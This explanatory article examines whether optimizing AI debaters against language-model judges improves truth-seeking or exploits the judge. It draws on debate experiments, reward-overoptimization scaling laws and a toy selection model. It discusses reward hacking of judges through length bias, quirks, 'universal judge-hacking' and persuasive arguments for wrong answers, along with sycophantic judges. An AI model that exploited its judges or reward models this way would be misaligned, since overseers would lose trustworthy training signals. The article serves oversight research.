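# Optimizing AI debaters against model judges: better truth-seeking or exploitation of the judge?

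## What does it mean to optimize a debater against a model judge?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check directly. Two models argue over a question or a proposed solution, and a less knowledgeable judge reads the exchange and decides which is right. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on keeping supervision accurate when a system is more capable than its overseer.

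AI debate was originally designed for a human judge. Most experiments now use a language model instead (a model judge) and optimize the debaters against it. Researchers either sample many arguments and keep the ones the judge rates most convincing, or train the debaters with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Debaters usually win more often afterwards, but it is less clear that the judge reaches the right answer more often, or that the debaters argue for it more often.

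### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same. They learn by self-play, with a model competing against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero learned chess and Go. The debate serves to train the agents, so after training only the opening answer is needed.

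One of their examples is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this beforehand and sees only the line of argument that the two sides thought decisive, not a full list of considerations.

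All of this rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Counting primes shows how this could be true even with a very limited judge. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below some enormous number, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half and Bob picks again, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, to computations that stay feasible as problems grow) can solve problems in the class P on its own and can check one agent's answers to problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide everything in PSPACE, a class that contains both and that most theorists believe is far larger.

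Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and left experiments to determine whether real judges are good enough. They also admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but argued that the opponent gains by exposing any deception.

Their small experiment gave some support to both the hope and the worry. Two agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit, each claimed a different digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier was a frozen judge, trained beforehand on random pixels and not updated during the debates, while the agents searched through thousands of possible continuations for the moves that would sway it. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. The lies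 that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. This was probably because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest agent could not point to the dark gap that a real 8 would have filled.

### Consultancy, the one-sided comparison

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers need a version of debate without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. They designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true from false, the model learns to sound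 truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the consultancy judge.

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer in half the runs. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and also test open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. A result that holds up against open consultancy is stronger evidence for debate.

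### Hidden stories and visible solutions

AI systems in 2018 were worse than people at most tasks, so nobody could directly test how well people supervise a system more capable than themselves. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for greater skill. Michael and colleagues built a test bed on this idea, and it became the standard one.

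It uses QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The experimenters take science-fiction stories from it because general knowledge barely helps with an invented plot. They keep only the hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but readers with unlimited time got right. Of the four answers to each question, they keep the correct one and the best distractor, the wrong answer that careful readers judged most tempting. Each debater must defend one of the two. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote.

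In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a debate lasts three rounds. Both sides write at the same time, with at most 150 words each per round. A program checks every quotation against the text and marks those that match, and the judge is told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues say the method depends on this. Without verified quotes, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which it was right.

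In a newer format, nothing is hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem, and another, the critic, attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this format to competition mathematics. The judge, a smaller model than the debaters, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic's is the remainder, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic is therefore rewarded for a rejection even when the solution is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses programming problems and logic puzzles, and allows the critic to agree with the proposer.

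The two set-ups test different abilities. With a hidden story, a debater can help just by quoting the right sentence, and Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can read the passage too. With a visible solution, the judge can already see everything and needs help checking it. That is closer to supervising a coding agent, and a good result on QuALITY doesn't guarantee one there.

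### Four ways to keep score

Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have the two debaters swap sides and average each debater's win rates from the two sides. A debater that wins 60 of 100 debates on one side and 70 of 100 on the other has a win rate of 65%.

Elo rating comes from chess and condenses results against many opponents into one number. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is

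1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater with a lead of 100 Elo points wins about 64% of the time, and one with a lead of 200 points wins about 76%. Win rate and Elo both measure persuasiveness, and neither requires anyone to know the correct answers, so both can be used as targets on questions that nobody can yet answer.

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answers, so measuring it requires knowing those answers. Researchers usually measure it in self-play, where neither side has the better debater. For consultancy, they average the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer and when it argues for an incorrect one. A judge that accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is correct and 60% of the time when it is incorrect has an accuracy of 90% in the first case and 40% in the second, or 65% overall.

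Khan and colleagues give each debater two Elo ratings, one for debates in which it argues for the correct answer and one for debates in which it argues for the wrong answer. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy depends only on the gap between these ratings. If the model's rating is 100 points higher when it argues for the correct answer, the judge should be right about 64% of the time, however good a debater the model is overall.

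In the proposer-critic format, proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's solutions that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. Suppose a proposer solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The proposer's win rate is 85%, its accuracy is 70%, and the judge's accuracy is 75%. A judge that accepted everything would still be right 70% of the time. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues in 2026 report the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which blind guessing scores about zero, and Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

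Which of these figures matters depends on the purpose of the debate. Elasky and colleagues treat debate as a way to label answers as correct or incorrect, so the relevant figure is judge accuracy. The kind of error also matters, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning in the next model, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

When debate is used to train the proposer, the judge's verdict is a means of improving the proposer's answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post accompanying the 2026 paper of the same name, that only the proposer's first answer is used in deployment. They even accept that the critic may lie, provided that the proposer's answers get better. The research group Arcadia Alignment likewise uses proposer accuracy as its final measure. Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy can differ,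 because a harsh judge that rejects many good solutions can still train a proposer well as long as it rejects bad ones more often.

### Why models replace people as judges

Irving and colleagues already expected human time to run short and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, which could then judge most of the debates. The number of debates has since grown well beyond what people could judge. In one experiment, Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which makes 50,000 complete debates per problem. A model judge scored them for about $3. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from model judges. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and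 reward, requires fast verdicts on that scale.

The other obstacle is length. A single attempt by an AI agent at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), and Brown-Cohen and Kenton think it is hopelessly impractical for people to judge such material quickly. They expect current models to supply the rewards for training the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the outcome.

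Model judges therefore have two roles, which are easy to confuse. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the model stood in for a human to save money and time, so the results are useful only as far as they carry over to humans. Carro and colleagues did find a difference between the two, with debate improving the accuracy of human judges but mostly not that of weaker models. In the future that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, the model is the actual judge, and the debaters will learn from its own errors.

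### Where the reward comes from

A 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes a very simple version of the training signal. One model writes an argument for each of the two answers to a QuALITY question, and the judge reads both arguments and gives each answer a raw score. The reward for an argument is its answer's score minus the other answer's score, so the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If answer A gets 2.0 and answer B gets 0.5, the argument for A earns a reward of 1.5 and the argument for B gets a penalty of 1.5. Training then makes the model more likely to write arguments like the one for A.

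In best-of-n sampling, the debater writes n arguments, and the one that a judge or selector model scores highest goes into the debate. This uses the same kind of signal as training but leaves the debater unchanged. Popular accounts sometimes confuse this with training. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* described Khan and colleagues' debaters as trained to be persuasive, although the main results came from picking the best of 16 samples.

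Either way, the debater moves toward whatever the judge approves of. It may win more because it now finds the decisive sentence in the story or the faulty step in a proof, or because it writes longer arguments, which the judge tends to believe. Khan and colleagues capped the length of every transcript because of this bias. Length is in this case a judge quirk, a feature of arguments that sways a particular judge for reasons unrelated to truth. Winning through the judge's errors is judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

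A debater's win rate goes up whether it gets better at truth-seeking or at exploiting the judge. To tell which has improved, experimenters need questions whose answers they know, and preferably also a held-out judge that played no part in selecting or training the debaters.

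## How can a debater win more often without the judge learning more?

A debater that starts winning more often may have found better evidence, which tends to help the true side because that side has more evidence to find. It may also have become more persuasive generally, since a confident tone or a well-organized case sways most judges whether or not the debater is right. Or it may have found a quirk of the judge, such as a stock phrase that one model rates highly and other models ignore.

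Whether a tactic counts as general persuasion or as exploiting a judge's quirk depends on which judges one compares. Writing long arguments to win exploits a quirk if only one judge favors them, but it is general persuasion if most judges do.

An argument can also lead the judge to the correct verdict even though it contains a mistake. In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming debates, the critic attacked a program that relied on a guessed formula. In one version of the critique, the critic tried the formula on small cases, concluded each time that it matched, and insisted that it must fail on larger ones. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In another version, the critic claimed that the formula gives 6 for a case where the right answer is 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the right answer for that case is 5, not 4. A critic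 that made the same mistake about a correct program might have won just as easily.

Experimenters can show the same debates to a second judge that the debater wasn't trained against. If the debater wins just as often, a quirk unique to the original judge can't explain its success. But the debater may still be winning through general persuasion, since a confident falsehood may convince both judges, or through a quirk that the two judges share because their training was similar. If the debater wins less often, its earlier wins may have come from a quirk of the original judge, or the second judge may be too weak to follow good evidence.

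### Choosing the best of n arguments

In Khan and colleagues' best-of-16 experiments, the debater model reads the story, its assigned answer and the debate so far, then writes 16 candidate arguments separately. A selector model, which, like the judge, has not read the story, estimates for each candidate how likely the judge would be to choose that debater's answer. The candidate with the highest estimate goes into the transcript. Both debaters do this in every round. The selector and the judge are both GPT-4-Turbo.

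Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much selection changes the arguments that reach the judge. For each argument, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, and then averages over the arguments that selection lets through. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Every argument the model could write has a position u in a ranking by score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in this ranking. The best of n samples lands at or below u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of an argument at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor, averaged over the selected arguments, is log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Each further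 doubling of n adds a little less than 0.7 nats, so a thousand samples reach only about 5.9 nats.

The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, which is a safe assumption for arguments of about a hundred words.

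They also proved that, by the selector's own scoring, the selected output beats a fresh sample from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. At n = 16 that is 94%, because the fresh sample has a one-in-17 chance of being the best of all 17 samples.

### Overoptimization in reward models

The idea that such gains eventually turn into losses comes from research on reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the person with a large "gold" reward model and used its preferences to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. As the proxy score kept rising, the gold score rose at first, then flattened and often fell.

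If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gains, and β describes how fast overoptimization reduces them. Under the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell.

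Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Quality improves by less than the proxy score suggests, but it never gets worse. It can fall only if the relation between proxy and quality breaks down. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then makes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

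The 2022 experiments used proxies with at most 3 billion parameters, but later research found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

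Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. By that law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the attainable gain by only about 40%.

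All these curves describe the quality of single responses. In debate, a frozen model judge replaces the proxy and chooses between two optimized responses.

### A toy model of selection

Aouad and colleagues found that reward optimization behaves much like choosing from a series of normally distributed random numbers with noisy feedback. The same process can serve as a simple model of debate, with numbers made up for illustration.

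Suppose the judge's score for an argument is the sum of two independent parts, evidence and quirk, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average. Aouad and colleagues prove a bound that limits this average to about 1.92 for any method that moves the same 1.84 nats from the original model. The total score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so choosing the best of 16 arguments raises it by 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Evidence and quirk contribute equally to the variance, so each accounts for half of the gain. The score from a held-out judge that responds to the same evidence but lacks the quirk rises by only 1.25.

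If we add general persuasion as a third part of the same size, the original judge's score rises by about 3.06, with evidence, persuasion and quirk each contributing about 1.02. The held-out judge's score rises by 2.04. Half of that gain comes from persuasion, but we can't tell this from the held-out judge's scores.

So far only one debater has improved. In self-play both sides choose their best arguments, and the judge's accuracy depends on which side gains more. Let the true side start 0.5 ahead on average, and let the judge pick whichever side scores higher. Call the standard deviation of a side's scores its spread. At n = 16 each side gains 1.77 times its own spread, so the true side's lead becomes

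0.5 + 1.77 × (spread of the true side − spread of the false side).

The table shows the lead for three pairs of spreads, along with the judge's accuracy in self-play and the win rate of a best-of-16 debater against an opponent that writes only one argument. The win rate is averaged over both sides of the question.

| Spread, true side / false side | Lead at n = 1 | Lead at n = 16 | Judge accuracy at n = 1 | Judge accuracy at n = 16 | Win rate of best-of-16 against one sample |
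|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 65% | 90% | 89% |
| 1 / 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64% | 75% | 92% |
| 1 / 1.3 | 0.5 | about 0 | 62% | 50% | 94% |

In the bottom row, the optimized debater wins 94% of its debates against an unoptimized one, the highest rate in the table, but when both debaters are optimized, the judge is no more accurate than chance. Selection has made the debater better at defending the truth, but has improved its defense of falsehoods even more. Win rate and Elo rating also rise in the top row, where the judge becomes much more accurate, so a rise in either doesn't show which case has occurred.

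If both sides' arguments vary equally in quality, choosing the best of 16 leaves the true side's lead unchanged. Accuracy still rises because the true side is less likely to lose by happening to write a poor argument.

It is hard to predict which side will have the wider spread of scores. The false side has less real evidence to find, which limits how good its best argument can be, but it has more freedom to invent. Khan and colleagues found a wider gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the 16 candidates on the false side. In the toy model, this would mean that selection helps the false side more, but real scores need not follow a normal distribution. The benefit of selection depends on how far the best argument stands above the average one, and a few terrible arguments can also produce a wide gap. Khan and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the false side's many poor arguments,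 which selection removed. Their judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, so the bottom row does not describe their debates.

In consultancy, there is no opposing score to offset the gains from selection, so the judge can only compare the consultant's score with some standard of its own. Suppose correct consultants average 0.25 above that standard and incorrect ones 0.25 below it, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without selection, the judge is right about 60% of the time. When every consultant submits the best of 16 arguments, nearly all of them clear the standard, so the judge accepts almost everything and its accuracy falls to 50%. In a debate, the same gains on both sides would have cancelled out. A judge that knew about the selection could raise its standard, but a frozen judge can't learn to do this from experience. Khan and colleagues likewise found that selection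 made consultancy less accurate.

### Does selection stand in for training?

Best-of-n takes much less compute than training, so it would be useful if it predicted what training would do. People argued about this on the discussion forum LessWrong in response to Khan and colleagues' paper. One commenter had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the team had trained debaters on gradients from the judge, which would show how to change an argument to shift the verdict. Because the team had only selected among samples, the commenter thought the result would generalize much less, but granted that nobody can take gradients from a human judge either. Members of the team disagreed. One called best-of-n a very good approximation of reinforcement learning, while another said that it approximates moderate amounts of training and that real training would apply far more pressure.

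The reward-model experiments partly support the team. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but its gold score peaked higher.

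Aouad and colleagues also found that best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning followed the same law. But the idealized form only shifted probability among 8,192 responses that the original model had already written for each prompt, so it could not produce new ones. The researchers leave tests with actual training to future work.

The disagreement is about arguments that the original model almost never writes. Best-of-n sampling can make an argument at most n times more likely. At n = 16, a trick that the model produces once in 100,000 attempts would still appear less than once in 6,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Once a trick earns a reward, the next update makes it more common, so it appears in more samples and earns more rewards.

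Unlike best-of-n, training also carries habits from one question to the next, so it can reinforce a trick that sways the judge on every topic. Arcadia Alignment calls this "universal judge-hacking" and says its own best-of-n experiments could miss it.

In the same discussion, Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, imagined human debaters who knew that their judge was a language model. He expected them to try many strange adversarial strategies, and would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy. But he would not have counted that heavily against debate, because he thought the language models of the time were far more vulnerable to such attacks than people were.

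Arcadia Alignment considers success under best-of-n necessary, but not sufficient, for training to work. It may not even be necessary, because best-of-n seldom turns up rare behavior, whether good arguments or tricks, and training might teach a critic to find counterexamples that it almost never produces by chance. Still, if 16 samples are enough to mislead a frozen judge, training against that judge is risky, and thousands of training steps may turn up a way to mislead it even when 16 samples do not.

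## Does choosing the most persuasive arguments make the judge more accurate?

In early 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that a model judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. They built debaters of widely varying persuasiveness and had each one debate a copy of itself. To them, the result suggested that training models to win debates might lead to more truthful outcomes. However, it came from a single reading task, and the models are now several generations old.

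### Twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four language models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) by varying how much help each model had with its arguments. Some debaters submitted the first argument they wrote. Others used best-of-n, which picks the best of n arguments, with n as high as 32. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic model that had read the story wrote up to 16 critiques of a draft, a selector picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft. A few debaters combined best-of-n with critique-and-refinement.

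Both sides write at the same time, so the selector, GPT-4-Turbo with no access to the story, had to score each candidate argument before the opponent's real argument existed. It scored the candidate alongside a placeholder in which the opponent only insisted that it was right.

Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which each round pairs players who have similar scores and have not yet met. Four rounds took 40 pairings, compared with 190 if every debater had met every other. In each pairing, the two debaters argued over 291 questions and then swapped sides, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues then chose the Elo ratings that best predicted all the win rates, with the rating of Claude 2.1 with a single sample fixed at zero.

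In the second stage, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, so quirks of the questions used to set its rating could not help it. The judge's accuracy rose with the debater's Elo rating. The same trend appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates.

When GPT-4-Turbo chose the best of 16 arguments on both sides, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time. It was right 54% of the time in consultancy and 48% with no help, which is about chance with two answers. A judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and reading the story.

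### How much of the trend comes from selection?

The 20 debaters differed both in their underlying model and in how they chose arguments. A better model has better reading comprehension and finds better quotes, so its debates could be more useful to the judge even if selecting arguments had no effect. Khan and colleagues report that the underlying model was the best predictor of persuasiveness.

Their tournament results can be used to compare the two influences. The table shows some of the win rates with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and the Elo lead each implies. A win rate of w implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)).

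| Debater | Opponent | Win rate | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one sample | 77% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 | Claude 2.1, one sample | 60% | 70 |
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 56% | 39 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 | 53% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 8 | 50% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | GPT-4-Turbo, one sample | 50% | 3 |
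| Claude 2.1, one sample | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | 58% | 54 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one sample | Claude 2.1, one sample | 58% | 57 |

Selection helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model, a great deal, but with 16 attempts at every argument it still lost to Claude 2.1 with one attempt. GPT-4-Turbo gained little from more than four samples and almost nothing from more than eight. Critique-and-refinement helped GPT-4-Turbo even less. Arguments it rewrote using the best of 16 critiques beat its unrevised arguments in only 50.4% of debates.

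Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness levels off beyond 16 samples. They suggest that the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, may have been too high at 32 samples. But the debaters with 8 and 16 samples used the same temperature and already differed little in persuasiveness.

That is surprising if every argument is equally likely to be the best, because the best of 24 candidates, 16 from one debater and 8 from the other, should then come from the larger set two-thirds of the time. Part of the explanation must be that some questions favor one answer so heavily that a slightly better argument doesn't change the outcome. The selector may also have been unable to distinguish between good arguments. In an example from Khan and colleagues, it gave one argument a more than 99.9% chance of winning and another about 95%. Almost any argument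 seems likely to win against an empty placeholder, so the choice among good ones depended on tiny differences.

As a result, the GPT-4-Turbo debaters barely differ in persuasiveness, so it is hard to tell from them whether persuasiveness affects accuracy. Small differences in accuracy between these debaters could also easily be chance, because an accuracy of 76% on 400 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, call the relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4.

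The evidence is better for lower-rated debaters. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison using only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-n, and judge accuracy still rose with win rate. This comparison still mixes two models, but selection alone moved Claude 2.1 by roughly 110 Elo points between n = 1 and n = 16, which leaves more room for a real effect. The comparison is also flawed because debaters with a single sample used a lower temperature than those with several, so going from one sample to four changed both settings.

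Choosing the most persuasive arguments probably made the judge more accurate when it improved a middling debater. The experiment provides little evidence either way about the strongest debaters in the tournament, which are the closest to the systems that debate is meant to supervise.

### Is the truth easier to argue?

Khan and colleagues explain their result by saying that telling the truth is easier than lying in debates about these stories. Irving and colleagues based the original proposal on this assumption. Debaters had higher Elo ratings when defending the correct answer than the wrong one, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues call this weak evidence for the assumption.

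The growing gap adds less evidence than it appears to, because it measures nearly the same thing as judge accuracy in self-play, in different units. Both would also rise if selection only made debaters more consistent, as in the toy model with equal spreads. Greater consistency would still help the judge, but the gains become small once a debater rarely writes a poor argument.

The arguments themselves provide more direct support. For every underlying model, debaters that used best-of-n or critique-and-refinement included more verified quotes on average than those that didn't. Weaker debaters were more likely to make quotes up. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotes, so selection favored arguments that contained them. A story presumably has more passages that support the correct answer than seem to support the wrong one, so when debaters compete on quotes, the one defending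 the correct answer should have an advantage.

If this is right, the quote checker may be a large part of the reason. The judge was even more accurate when it saw the quotes without the arguments around them. Kenton and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and doubted that human supervisors would have a quote checker when they oversee much more capable systems.

Refutation, which is how debate is supposed to expose a lie, seems to have contributed little to this result. Khan and colleagues varied the length of the debates from one to six rounds. Neither side sees the other's argument in the first round, so refutation can only begin in the second. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was no more accurate after long debates than after short ones, and weaker judges became less accurate after the second round. The judge seems to have relied mainly on comparing the evidence each side presented.

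The true side's advantage may also come from the debaters' reluctance to argue for wrong answers. Their developers had trained them to be honest, and a debater assigned the wrong answer would sometimes concede. A concession tells the judge which answer is correct, so it raises accuracy without providing evidence about debate itself. One small change to the consultant's prompt produced concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. Because concessions lower win rates and Elo, Khan and colleagues tuned their prompts to increase those measures instead of judge accuracy.

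Concessions may have inflated the true side's advantage for every debater, but they can't easily explain why accuracy rose with selection. Selecting for persuasive arguments would remove concessions and so help the false side.

What a debater believes could matter too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports separate Elo ratings for models arguing for and against their prior position, and finds that they were more persuasive when arguing for it. Truth and belief are hard to separate on Khan and colleagues' questions, because GPT-4-Turbo answers more than nine in ten correctly when it can read the story, so the debater arguing for the correct answer usually believes it. Better models hold more true beliefs about the story, which would give them a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. Choosing the most persuasive arguments doesn't change a model's beliefs, so this could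 explain the differences between models but not an improvement within one model.

The distinction matters most on questions where a strong model is confidently wrong, because those questions most need outside supervision. If debaters are persuasive because they argue for what they believe, their debates will lead the judge toward the model's mistakes.

### Why did persuasive consultants make the judge worse?

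In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as selection made consultants more persuasive. Selection helped those arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers, so selection has more room to improve arguments for incorrect ones, including by finding deceptive approaches.

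Some of the decline is simple arithmetic. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of correct consultants and a fraction b of incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each,

- the consultant's win rate is (a + b)/2
- the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2.

If the win rate is 90%, even a judge that accepts every correct consultant must accept 80% of the incorrect ones, so its accuracy can't be higher than 60%.

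Arnesen and colleagues call Khan and colleagues' judge overly sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with whoever is speaking, because it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In their own experiments, an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were right and none had yet been trained to persuade it. They retrained the judge before comparing the two protocols.

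Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy therefore depends partly on a judge that was unusually bad at consultancy. A judge that accounts for half of all consultants being wrong should be harder to convince. Still, debate does protect against this weakness, because a judge that tends to agree with everyone has to disagree with one of the two debaters. Debate's 28-point lead over the judge's unaided guesses doesn't depend on how consultancy performed.

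### Reading tasks and reasoning tasks

Before settling on hidden stories, Khan and colleagues tried debate without them, unsuccessfully. When GPT-4 acted as both debaters and judge on ten standard benchmarks, debate beat the usual ways of prompting a single model on only one, TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also failed to improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2. Khan and colleagues suspected that the judge was too poor at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

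A few months later, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. Three were reading tasks with an article that only the debaters could see. Five were closed tasks, in which the debaters were more capable than the judge but had the same information. These covered school mathematics, formal logic, general academic knowledge, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth task combined text and images.

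To study persuasiveness, the researchers used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. Each side made only an opening argument. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, and they repeated the analysis with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge. Their Elo formula divides by 500 instead of the usual 400, so a 100-point lead means a 61% win rate instead of 64%, and their ratings are not directly comparable with Khan and colleagues'.

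All five debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer. On the reading tasks, this advantage grew slightly with Elo rating, and the judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters. On the closed tasks, the advantage was often clear but didn't grow consistently with persuasiveness. The debaters' ratings also differed less on these tasks, as did the judge's accuracy after hearing each debater. Results were similar with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge, except that Gemma 7B rated relatively higher. Kenton and colleagues describe the overall effect as positive but small and doubt that Khan and colleagues' finding holds reliably on other tasks.

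The five debaters were built from four different models, so the trend on the reading tasks mostly reflects differences in ability. Only the comparison between the two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 isolates the effect of selecting arguments. Choosing the best of four arguments raised that model's Elo rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. This best-of-n selection is meant to stand in for training, so Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign for training debaters this way.

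The test is limited because it used only four samples and a different selection method from the one Khan and colleagues used. Gemini Pro 1.5 compared the four arguments and picked the most persuasive, whichever model judged the debate. When the judge was a different model, this selected for what Gemini Pro 1.5 rated as persuasive rather than what actually swayed that judge.

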